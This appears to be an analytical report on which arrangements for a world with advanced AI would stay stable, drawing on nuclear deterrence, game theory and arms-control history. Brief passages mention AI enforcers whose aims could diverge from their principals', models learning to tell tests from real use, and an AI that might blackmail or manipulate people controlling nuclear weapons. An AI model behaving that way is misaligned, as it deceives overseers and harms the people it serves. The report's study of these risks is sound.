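# What Would Make a World with Advanced AI Stable Without Constant Restraint

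## The question, the candidate end states and the terms

Peace between two armed rivals can hold because an attack would fail, or because each side has so far chosen not to launch an attack that would succeed. The two situations look alike from outside, but the second lasts only if every new leader on both sides makes the same choice again. In the first, the rivals can hate each other and change governments without much danger. Proposals for a world with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) differ in the same way. Some would last because no state, company or group could gain by breaking them, and others would last only while those who could gain hold back. Anyone judging a proposal needs to know which kind it is before a rival tests it.

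A calculation by the economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of the theory of nuclear deterrence, makes the contrast exact. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, supposed that a country needs 100 missiles left after a surprise attack in order to punish the attacker enough to deter him, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground. Against 200 missiles the attacker has to fire just over 200. Against 400 he has to destroy three-quarters of them, which takes more than 800, and against 800 he needs more than 2,400. (One shot at every target halves the force, so an attacker facing N missiles needs about N × log₂(N/100) of his own.)

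Two rivals with 400 missiles each are therefore safe from one another, since neither has 800. If each has only 150, neither is safe. An attacker can fire just over 100, destroy just over 50, leave the other side with fewer than 100, and still have nearly 50 in reserve. Peace between those two countries depends on both choosing not to attack. The pair with more missiles is safer, even though the quarrel and the type of weapon are the same in both cases.

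### Three classes of arrangement

An arrangement is *self-enforcing* when each party keeps to it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. For example, drivers keep to the agreed side of the road even when nobody is enforcing the rule, because switching sides would put them in the path of oncoming traffic.

On a tram line without barriers, riders buy tickets because inspectors come often enough, and the fine is high enough, that riding without one isn't worth the risk. This arrangement is *maintained*, which means it is self-enforcing only while the parties keep up their monitoring, defenses or credible threats. *Forbearance* means not taking an action that one could take and would gain from. An unattended egg stand with a box for the money depends on it, because any passer-by could take eggs without paying.

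Gain here means power, security and wealth, which a successor with a different conscience would want too. It does not include a clear conscience. Most people would feel bad about stealing eggs, but if that counted as a loss, every arrangement that anyone has ever kept would be self-enforcing and the distinction would be useless.

An arrangement's class does not depend on whether it is signed. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) pointed to the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union were then observing without a formal agreement or inspection rights. He thought each side would probably resume testing if the other did, and that expectation is also the main sanction behind a signed treaty. Even a ratified treaty rests on forbearance if a party could profit from breaking it undetected.

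Maintained arrangements are easy to mistake for self-enforcing ones because good maintenance prevents the problems that would show it is needed. When nearly everyone on a well-run tram has a ticket, the inspectors can seem unnecessary. Nuclear deterrence also needs maintenance, because it depends on the force that would survive a first strike, which depends in turn on what the attacker builds next. A common belief in the 1950s was that a few bombs on each side made aggression pointless. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disagreed in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, noting that one outmoded bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1959 presentation of his case, concluded that deterrent strength must be "dynamic, not static".

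Strategists never agreed on how much upkeep the nuclear balance needed. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) asks why the superpowers needed arms control at all if a few survivable weapons were enough. Yet after the treaties of 1972 capped numbers, the United States spent enormous sums on accuracy, stealth and speed, which arguably worked against stability. An arrangement can keep the same terms and signatories while the incentives behind it change.

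### Terms from AI

The candidates below concern general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Building them takes *compute*, meaning the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI. According to estimates collected in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), the compute used in notable frontier training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these give more than tenfold annual growth in effective training compute. Improvements that developers add after the initial training raise the figure above thirtyfold.

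*Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress is likely to happen in less than ten years. To convey the pace, they imagine the last hundred years happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

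A *breakout* is an open or secret advance beyond agreed limits, made to gain a lead. The *response window* is the time others have to detect and answer a breakout before it succeeds. An intelligence explosion would increase the reward for a breakout and shorten the response window. For that reason alone, an arrangement that works among slow-moving rivals may fail among fast-moving ones.

### Five candidate end states

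An *end state* is a lasting distribution of AI capability among states, companies, small groups and AI systems, together with the rules that accompany it. Three of the five end states below resemble scenarios in RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), which summarizes eight possible futures with AGI.

In RAND's "The New '90s" a single power dominates. To last, such an order needs a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep that position. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that has it must still turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a tolerable cost. If the lead is decisive, rivals cannot break the order, but the dominant power can still break every promise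 it has made to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore count agreements to share power among the things that are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. A faction could also seize the lead from within by capturing the government or company that holds it. The same order can thus be self-enforcing for the weak but depend on forbearance by the strong, so it has to be classified separately for each party.

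A few rivals might instead hold one another in check, as in RAND's "Cold War 2". Each would need something that survives the others' best attack, or a credible way to stop their projects. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an example of the second approach, in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The main threat to this balance is a rival that finds a way to disarm the rest or to finish an intelligence explosion before they can respond. Most people who worry about an AI race expect speed to be destabilizing, but Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability.

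Under a verified limit on capability, states agree to stop short of superintelligence and check that the others have stopped. RAND calls a global halt "The Corked Bottle". Many actors could break such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that an American pause alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement would last until the next closest actor caught up, likely a couple of years. Signatories are a risk too, because a state that keeps its chips could still use them to break the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips with built-in controls on their use, measures the risk by how much defecting first raises a state's chance of winning the race.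 Agreements that rest on verification alone may do badly by this measure, since a party could defect suddenly. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models several strategic worlds, and in one of them both states find it rational to pause.

Wide access to strong AI, combined with defenses that hold, would spread capability instead of capping or concentrating it. Its supporters count on *defensive acceleration*, speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the attacks they are meant to stop. Almost anyone with access could try to break this order. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more in early 2026, and one in ten million of those users is 70 people. Stability cannot depend on all of them choosing restraint, so it has to come entirely from the defenses. The standing objection is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable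 world hypothesis", which holds that some technology may make mass destruction too easy for any ordinary defense to prevent. There was a sign of this difficulty in 2025, when several AI companies added safeguards to new models because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

The last candidate is an order that AI systems enforce. States would assign these systems to detect and punish breaches, much as older disarmament plans gave the only remaining weapons to an international authority. In 1960 Schelling asked whether anyone would believe such an authority's threats, whether a surprise attack could destroy it, and whether it would lack the resolve to make an awful collective decision when an aggressor made only small encroachments. An AI enforcer might be more resolute than a committee. But the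 people who train it or can alter its instructions could turn it to their own ends, and the systems themselves could break the order if their aims differ from those of the parties they serve. Testing them in advance is an uncertain remedy because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which Bengio and colleagues list among the notable developments of the year before their report.

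### Where the question comes from, and why stable does not mean good

In a 1960 essay, Schelling framed the question as one of strategy. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage made war more likely even when both sides had it. This interest, he wrote, "does not depend on trust and good faith". He compared the standoff between two retaliatory forces to the exchange of hostages that ancient despots used to keep the peace with neighbors they hated.

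Gavin thinks that Schelling and his colleagues gave too much weight to the technology. In his account, wars have come mostly from deliberate political choices, and the long crisis over West Berlin ended in a political accommodation that included an American promise to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons. His criticism weakens any attempt to judge stability from a weapons count alone, since what a state stands to gain depends on what it wants. It weakens the arithmetic less, because an attacker with 400 missiles cannot do what takes 800, whatever its political ambitions.

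The long time horizon comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). He calls the goal *existential security*, a place where existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, "is low and stays low". Keeping the risk low is the harder requirement. *What is existential security* reports Ord's calculation that a constant risk of 1% per century gives humanity only another 100 centuries on average. A constant risk is therefore tolerable only if it is tiny. If the risk instead falls by a tenth every century (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the terms sum to just 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90.5%.

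Ord's calculation explains why forbearance is suspect. If each new leader of the two countries with 150 missiles each brings a 1% chance of attack, then after 69 leaders war is more likely than not to have happened, even though each leader looked safe individually.

Existential security also covers more than survival. Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction, and a dystopia is unrecoverable because it is stable. A dictatorship whose AI-run police and army no one can overthrow could be perfectly self-enforcing. Milder forms of stability also have drawbacks. Schelling himself called stabilized deterrence "a poor second best" to a peaceful world without arms. Stability between two parties can also harm others. Gavin points out that if the superpowers had fully accepted mutual vulnerability, they would have undercut the American guarantee to West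 Germany and might have pushed West Germany to build its own bomb. Because a stable state is hard to leave, people need to judge its value before they enter it.

People who work on the subject have more questions than designs. After a July 2025 workshop on what societies might settle into after AGI, co-organizer David Duvenaud said that "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). In 2026, the call for the third such meeting, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still included the question of what good stable states one might hope to reach.

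### The tests, in order

The first test of stability is whether keeping an arrangement is worth more to each party than breaking it. That depends on how decisive a lead would be, since parties have less reason to break out if they would gain little. The second test is the *offense-defense balance*, the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it, for a given pair of opponents and a given aim. A balance that favors defense helps only if the defenses arrive in time. Where defense falls short, parties may have to rely on threats, above all threats to sabotage a rival's AI project. Threats require detection, as does *verification*, which is how parties check that others keep an agreement. A separate test is whether the arrangement holds up over time, because growing compute can weaken a limit that worked when the parties signed it. The last test treats AI systems as parties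 that could break the arrangement themselves.

This report checks the answers against history, from arms treaties to the channel for AI talks that, as CNAS notes, the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up in May 2026. It then applies the tests to two detailed proposals for AI agreements.

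## When keeping an agreement pays better than breaking it

Suppose two states have agreed to stop short of superintelligence. Each can comply or break out, and its payoff depends on what the other does. A state that breaks out alone gets T (for temptation). Both states get C if both comply and R if both break out. A state that complies while the other breaks out gets S, the "sucker's payoff". People who think an AI agreement would collapse usually assume the order T > C > R > S, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Here are one state's payoffs, with illustrative numbers.

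| | Rival complies | Rival breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | C = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Break out** | T = 5 | R = 1 |

If the states make this choice only once, each does better by breaking out, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the agreement, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks out too. So both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by keeping the agreement.

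### A future worth protecting

The result can change if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each complies until the other breaks out, after which both race for good. Let w be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's, which reflects both its patience and the chance that there will be a next year. Complying forever is worth C + wC + w²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − w). Breaking out brings T once and R in every later year, or T + wR/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when

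w ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the numbers above, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A state with a weight of 0.9 gets 30 by complying and 14 by breaking out, so it complies. A state with a weight of 0.4 gets 5 by complying and about 5.7 by breaking out, so it breaks out.

*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) applies the same reasoning to business relationships that no court polices. In Telser's account, a party stops if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. In the example, the gain from stopping is 2 and the gain from continuing is 2w/(1 − w), so the two are equal when w is 0.5. A known final year would undermine the agreement from the start. Both states would break out in that year, so neither would have future gains to lose by breaking out the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier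 year.

### When no later round remains

The threat of punishment protects an agreement only if the victim of a betrayal could still punish it. The political scientist James Fearon illustrated this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) with two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Fearon pointed out that repeated interaction doesn't help them, because the one who trusts too long is killed and can't retaliate.

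A decisive breakout has the same effect. Let q be the chance that a breakout is decisive, so that the violator goes on receiving T every year. Otherwise the rival recovers and both race. The condition for complying is then

w(1 − q) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

With the illustrative payoffs, a state that gives future payoffs a weight of 0.9 breaks out once q exceeds about 44%. Above 50%, even a perfectly patient state breaks out. For AI, q depends on what a lead would let its holder do.

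Fearon's version for war uses the odds of victory. Suppose either side has a 70% chance of winning if it strikes first and a 30% chance if it strikes second, and fighting causes each side losses worth a tenth of what is at stake. Neither side will then settle for less than 60% of the stakes, so no division satisfies both. In general, at least one side will gain by attacking under any peaceful division when the first-strike advantage (here 40 points) exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting (here 20 points). Fearon doubted that history offers cases where this alone caused a war. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first in July 1914, but even they had previously lived at peace with the same military technology. He thought such advantages mostly make other quarrels harder to settle.

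### Catching a breakout in time

If punishment would come too late, the rival has to detect the breakout and answer it within the response window. Let p be the chance that it does, in which case the violator ends up in an ordinary race and gets R. Breaking out is then worth (1 − p)T + pR, and complying is at least as good when

p ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The ratio is the same as before, but it now sets a minimum for the detection rate instead of for patience. With the illustrative payoffs, that minimum is again 50%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, uses different payoffs and puts the minimum at only 32%. At that rate, a state that broke out anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A detection rate high enough to deter a government that weighs the payoffs correctly may therefore protect poorly against one that miscalculates.

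Cryptographers have studied parties who can be deterred by the risk of getting caught. Their protocols let people who distrust one another calculate something together, such as an election result, without revealing their own inputs. Designers used to assume either that participants would follow the rules, even if they snooped, or that they would do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added the *covert adversary*, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They measure protection by a *deterrence factor*, ε. If a strategy can succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest participants detect it with probability at least ε × p.

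One method resembles a spot check. One participant prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check that they were prepared correctly, then uses the remaining copy. Three copies, with a similar precaution for the inputs, give a deterrence factor of 0.5, and ten give about 0.9. More checking takes more work, so designers can choose how much to do based on how tempting it is to cheat.

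In the weaker form of Aumann and Lindell's guarantee, a cheater who is caught still learns the others' secrets, which they compare to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. A state that breaks the agreement may likewise keep the better models it has trained. If its payoff after detection is 2 instead of 1, the required chance of detection rises from 50% to 67%. If the payoff is 3, detection must be certain.

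Harsher penalties lower the requirement, to 20% if the violator's payoff falls to −5. A follow-up paper, *Calling Out Cheaters*, gives the honest party a certificate that proves cheating to outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame the innocent. The paper predicts that public humiliation or legal consequences will frighten cheaters so much that even a small deterrence factor would be enough. For a state, the certificate matters only if outsiders are still strong enough to act on it.

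### Whether the others will punish

Someone also has to want to carry out the punishment. Between two states this is easy, because once its rival has broken the agreement, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to comply. It is harder in larger groups. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do without them.

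Standard results on repeated games show that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) traced the difficulty to the countries that must punish violations. Doing so may hurt them too, and diplomats who can meet and talk may agree to overlook the offense.

In his simplest case, each country that cooperates bears a cost of 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If three countries cooperate, each ends up with 0.5. If one quits, the other two are left with −0.5 each, so they quit too, and all three end up with 0. If ten countries cooperate, each ends up with 7.5. If one quits, the other nine still get 6.5 each, which they would lose if they quit too, so they keep cooperating and the quitter gets 9.

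Larger groups of countries have more to gain from cooperation but are less able to enforce it. Barrett concluded that a treaty among all 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation by itself only when the total gains are small. Assuming that states always honor the treaties they sign hardly improved the result, because no norm obliges them to sign.

A treaty can get around the problem by changing the payoffs. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, includes trade sanctions between parties and non-parties, so staying out is costly. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable sanctions. For an AI limit, threatening that everyone will race if anyone breaks out is weak against a minor violator, because carrying out the threat would bring back the danger that led the parties to sign. Cutting off the violator's supply of chips would harm the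 others less, so that threat is easier to believe.

### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

In these examples the payoffs stay the same from year to year. AI could change them quickly, so an agreement that suits both sides now may soon stop suiting one of them. Fearon called this a *commitment problem*. Both states prefer some bargain to war, but neither can rely on the bargain because one of them will later have reason to break it.

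*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose two patient states dispute a territory worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.4 to each (half of the remaining 0.8). If one state's chance of winning will soon rise to 80%, it will be able to demand 0.64, the amount it could then expect from a war. That would leave the declining state with 0.36, so it does better to attack now. If the rival's chance will rise only to 70%, the declining state can expect to keep 0.44, so it does better to wait.

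The rising state would like to avoid an attack by promising to keep its demands modest, but both sides know it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong. Fearon stressed that the declining state fears the peace terms it will later have to accept, rather than a later invasion. In his example, Russian leaders before the First World War might have wished to reassure Austria and Germany by promising restraint in the Balkans, but such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thought this logic made Germany more willing to risk a war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

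*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to superintelligence. Rivals might accept another country's superintelligence if that country could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone. But a country with a decisive lead could break any earlier treaty, so its rivals may prefer to strike first. The essay suggests that better lie detection for leaders, or AI systems that refuse to help disempower other nations, might make the guarantee believable. Fearon's older remedy was for the rising state to give away some of its new strength, as European powers once did when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. The AI equivalent would be to hand over chips or access to models before the lead became decisive.

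The political scientist Dustin Tingley found that when one side expects to lose bargaining strength, patience makes war more likely, because that side gives more weight to the years when it will be weaker. This is the opposite of patience's effect in the repeated game. Far-sighted governments therefore help an agreement only if the agreement keeps the balance of power from shifting too far or too fast.

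### Reaching an agreement and holding it

Even when complying is worthwhile, mutual racing usually remains an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither party gains by changing course alone. A party that stops while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1. An end state can therefore be hard to reach even if it would be stable once reached.

The four payoffs can also be used to calculate how much trust a state needs to start complying. Suppose each state can either race throughout or comply until the other races. At a weight of 0.9, complying is the better choice if the state sees at least a 6% chance that its rival will do the same. At 0.6, which is still enough to sustain the agreement, it needs to see at least a 50% chance. The trust required also depends on the sucker's payoff, which is not in the ratio (T − C)/(T − R). If complying alone meant a loss of 10 in the first year instead of 0,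 the chance required at a weight of 0.9 would rise from 6% to about 41%.

Some writers think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that T is lower than C. In that case a state would not want to break out even if nobody were watching. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, concludes that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Fearon was skeptical that a pure trust dilemma could cause a war between two states, since they could resolve it by talking. If he is right, two governments that have talked at length and are still racing probably have a real temptation to break out.

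*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives formulas that allow a rough estimate of when fear of catastrophe outweighs the temptation to race. The figures here assume two equally capable states, a 15% risk of catastrophe when the winner has raced, a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty. If losing control of superintelligence would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable. Above that, each state pauses even if the other does not. If the winner's advantage is only 70% as large, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. These figures come from a one-shot model with two players, but they show that there can be a wide range in which a pause is easy to keep once states trust each other enough to start it.

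Bargaining adds a further delay. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into two steps, agreeing on terms and then enforcing them. When two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time, the terms are easier to enforce, but each side also has reason to hold out for better ones because it will have to live with them for longer.

### Classifying an arrangement by its payoffs

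If T is no higher than C, the arrangement is self-enforcing. Evidence for this would be that even a successful, undetected breakout leaves the violator worse off, perhaps because it can't control what it has built. The most optimistic government able to break out has to believe this, since it is the most likely to try. If T is higher than C but detection and punishment meet the threshold, the arrangement is maintained. If they fall short, the arrangement depends on forbearance, even if the parties signed sincerely.

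Whether states will keep an agreement depends on how C compares with T. The usual mistake is to compare C with R instead. Advocates of an agreement often show that everyone would be better off than in a race, which explains why states might want the agreement but is true in every prisoner's dilemma. Critics sometimes make a similar mistake when they treat a current race as proof that no agreement could last. A race between two states is equally consistent with a trust dilemma that they have not yet escaped.

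### The arithmetic of forbearance

When an arrangement depends on restraint, how long it is likely to last depends on how often restraint fails. If the chance of failure is 1% a year, for illustration, the arrangement has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99^100). If five actors each independently have a 1% yearly chance of breaking it, its chance of lasting 50 years is about 8% (0.99^250).

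If the yearly risks add up to H, the chance of survival is approximately e^(−H). If the yearly risk stays constant, H grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero, however small that risk is. A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a combined risk of about 1 in 9,500 a year. Split equally among five actors, that is about 1 in 47,000 each.

An arrangement has a real chance of lasting indefinitely only if its failure rate falls fast enough for H to level off, as in Ord's example of a risk that shrinks by a tenth every century. A slower decline may only postpone the end. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first year, 1/2 of 1% in the second, 1/3 of 1% in the third and so on. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is then about 91%, but H grows without limit, so the chance of survival still tends to zero.

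Assuming that the five actors fail independently is close to the worst case, giving about an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. The chance would be 7.7% if no two ever failed in the same year, and about 61% if all five always failed in the same years. Real governments share crises, so the answer is somewhere between 8% and 61%. But a crisis can also raise every actor's risk at once, and failing together doesn't help if each actor's own failure rate goes up.

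A constant rate is harder to defend, but concentrating the risk in occasional crises changes little. Replacing a steady 1% a year with one crisis per decade that carries a 10% risk lowers the chance of lasting a century from 37% to 35%. Uncertainty about the rate matters more. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting a century is about 53%. An arrangement that has lasted that long probably had the lower rate all along. Its survival is some evidence of safety, though it does not show that leaders are becoming more restrained. If new actors gained the capability, the total risk would go back up even if each one were as careful as the last.

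The calculation also assumes that the first failure is final. An egg stand that relies on honesty can lose a few eggs every week and stay open for years, because no single theft closes it. An agreement among states can last in the same way if the other states can recover when one breaks it. They have no chance to recover if a breakout gives one state a decisive strategic advantage.

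## Whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and what could restrain its holder

In the repeated game above, a fairly patient state breaks out once it sees more than about a 44% chance that its lead would be decisive. When the rival has nuclear weapons, that chance depends mainly on whether AI could stop the rival from striking back. Goldstein and Salib argued in Lawfare in 2025 that if nuclear deterrence survives AGI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If deterrence fails, they argued, every country is in danger, because states that are losing the ability to retaliate will take great risks to keep it.

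### What a surviving nuclear force protects

A *secure second strike* is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Wohlstetter's warning about obsolete bombers and Schelling's missile arithmetic both concerned this ability. Schelling also saw that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Building on that idea, Fearon's chapter in the Perry World House collection argues that AGI probably won't undo the nuclear revolution. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's present superiority has not changed that, and Fearon doubts that AI-driven growth would.

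Nuclear weapons protect a state's survival better than its lesser interests. Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which states bid by running risks. A leader in AI could still win disputes it cares about more than its rival does. It could also dominate countries that have neither a surviving nuclear force nor an ally willing to use one for them. A lead might become decisive against those countries long before it threatened Russia or China.

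### Three ways to disarm a nuclear power

Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways an attacker could avoid nuclear retaliation in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. The attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles the rival fires back.

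Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and mixes with noise. They also have tens of millions of square miles to search. Machine learning could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, satellites and underwater drones. The defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* includes the view of Edward Geist, who expects AI to help deception so much that it could act as a "fog of war machine".

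Road-mobile launchers are more exposed, because finding them largely means recognizing patterns in images. The United States probably collects more of this data than its analysts can review, and AI could process the rest. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so rivals have pictures to train AI on. But countries can protect launchers with netting, decoys and faster trucks, which are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

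A cyberattack on the command system may be the most plausible route. Even a bunker 700 meters underground, safe from a well-aimed missile, could be attacked through its digital links to the outside. Fearon proposes rigorous air-gapping, which means physically separating the system from other networks. He adds that disabling command networks would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He offers no remedy for an AI that could blackmail or manipulate the people who control the weapons, though he suspects that a country facing such an AI would have worse problems.

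Missile defense would have to stop nearly every missile, and missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Fearon points out that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory or hide them on the seabed. Concern about American missile defenses seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Such weapons might preserve deterrence, but they would also create new risks of accident and theft.

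The attacker needs nearly every part of the plan to succeed. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60%. To have a 99% chance of sinking them all, the attacker needs a 99.9% chance against each. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If one carrying 200 escapes and missile defenses stop 99% of its warheads, two still get through on average.

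However, the assumption that each submarine's chance of being sunk is independent of the others' favors the defender. A single breakthrough in sensing might expose all ten submarines at once, and the chance of sinking them all would then be close to 95%.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

Deterrence can fail well short of certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the temptation. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, D the damage to the attacker if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. Striking pays if the prize is worth more than

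(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. An attacker with an even chance of success strikes only if the prize is worth more than 102, which is more than it stands to lose. With a 95% chance of success, the prize needs to be worth only about 6.3, and with a 99% chance, about 2.

In practice, nobody could be confident of the 99%. Fearon and Winter-Levy both stress that a state cannot rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. Suppose a president is told that the chance of success is 99% but sees a 10% risk that the analysis is wrong and the real chance is 50%. The overall chance falls to about 94%, and the prize needed to justify an attack rises from 2 to about 7.3. This doubt makes a strike much less attractive but does not rule it out for a leader who thinks permanent dominance is worth 10.

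*Strategic Preemption* assumes that the winner of the AGI race would dominate in every domain, leaving the loser without a second strike. This assumes that a lead would be decisive, which is the point in dispute. Coates concludes that technical conditions make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI (forthcoming manuscript, cited in Patell and Guest, 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*).

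### Whether a lead could outrun the countermeasures

The case for a decisive lead depends on how fast AI advances. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, even against nuclear deterrents. Pimpale (2026) also argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead could undermine mutual assured destruction.

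*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The next decade would then bring a century of progress. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's service life. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary research. The leader might also be ahead in many fields at once, because AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together.

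The tenfold figure is an assumption, and Pruet and colleagues say nobody can yet soundly project AI's effect on science. Research also has to be turned into equipment, so Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. Covering the ocean floor with sensors would take time and rivals would see it happening, but better software for analyzing data a state already collects might give them no warning. Even with such software, the state would have to test the system, change its military plans and rehearse thousands of steps.

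A permanent ability to disarm a major nuclear power therefore looks unlikely on present evidence, but a temporary one is easier to imagine. A temporary ability could be enough to make a lead decisive, since a leader that used it successfully would have no nuclear rival left to catch up.

Fear of such an attack is dangerous even if the attack would fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States rely on resilience instead of an all-out race. This makes sense if a country can survive a rival's lead, because a state that knows it can survive has less reason to attack.

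A balance among nuclear-armed AI powers is stable without constant restraint if each one's retaliatory force would survive the leader's best possible attack, even in the months before new countermeasures are ready. States would have to keep updating their submarines, decoys and command systems to maintain that balance. If the leader could disarm the others with losses it would accept, their safety would depend on its restraint.

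Technological superiority does not guarantee political control, though people often equate the two when judging whether a lead would be decisive. The United States had overwhelming superiority over North Vietnam and the Taliban and lost both wars. But someone might still attempt an imperfect first strike, even though a perfect one is nearly impossible.

### What a dominant power could promise

The closest precedent for one country gaining a decisive advantage through AI is the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, when the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public would not tolerate a preemptive strike, and to their wish to avoid another war. A different government might have given these reasons less weight.

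Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could give rivals a firmer assurance. They want it to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, which they call *trampling*. The aim is to protect the United States from a preventive war by rivals who fear how powerful it will soon become.

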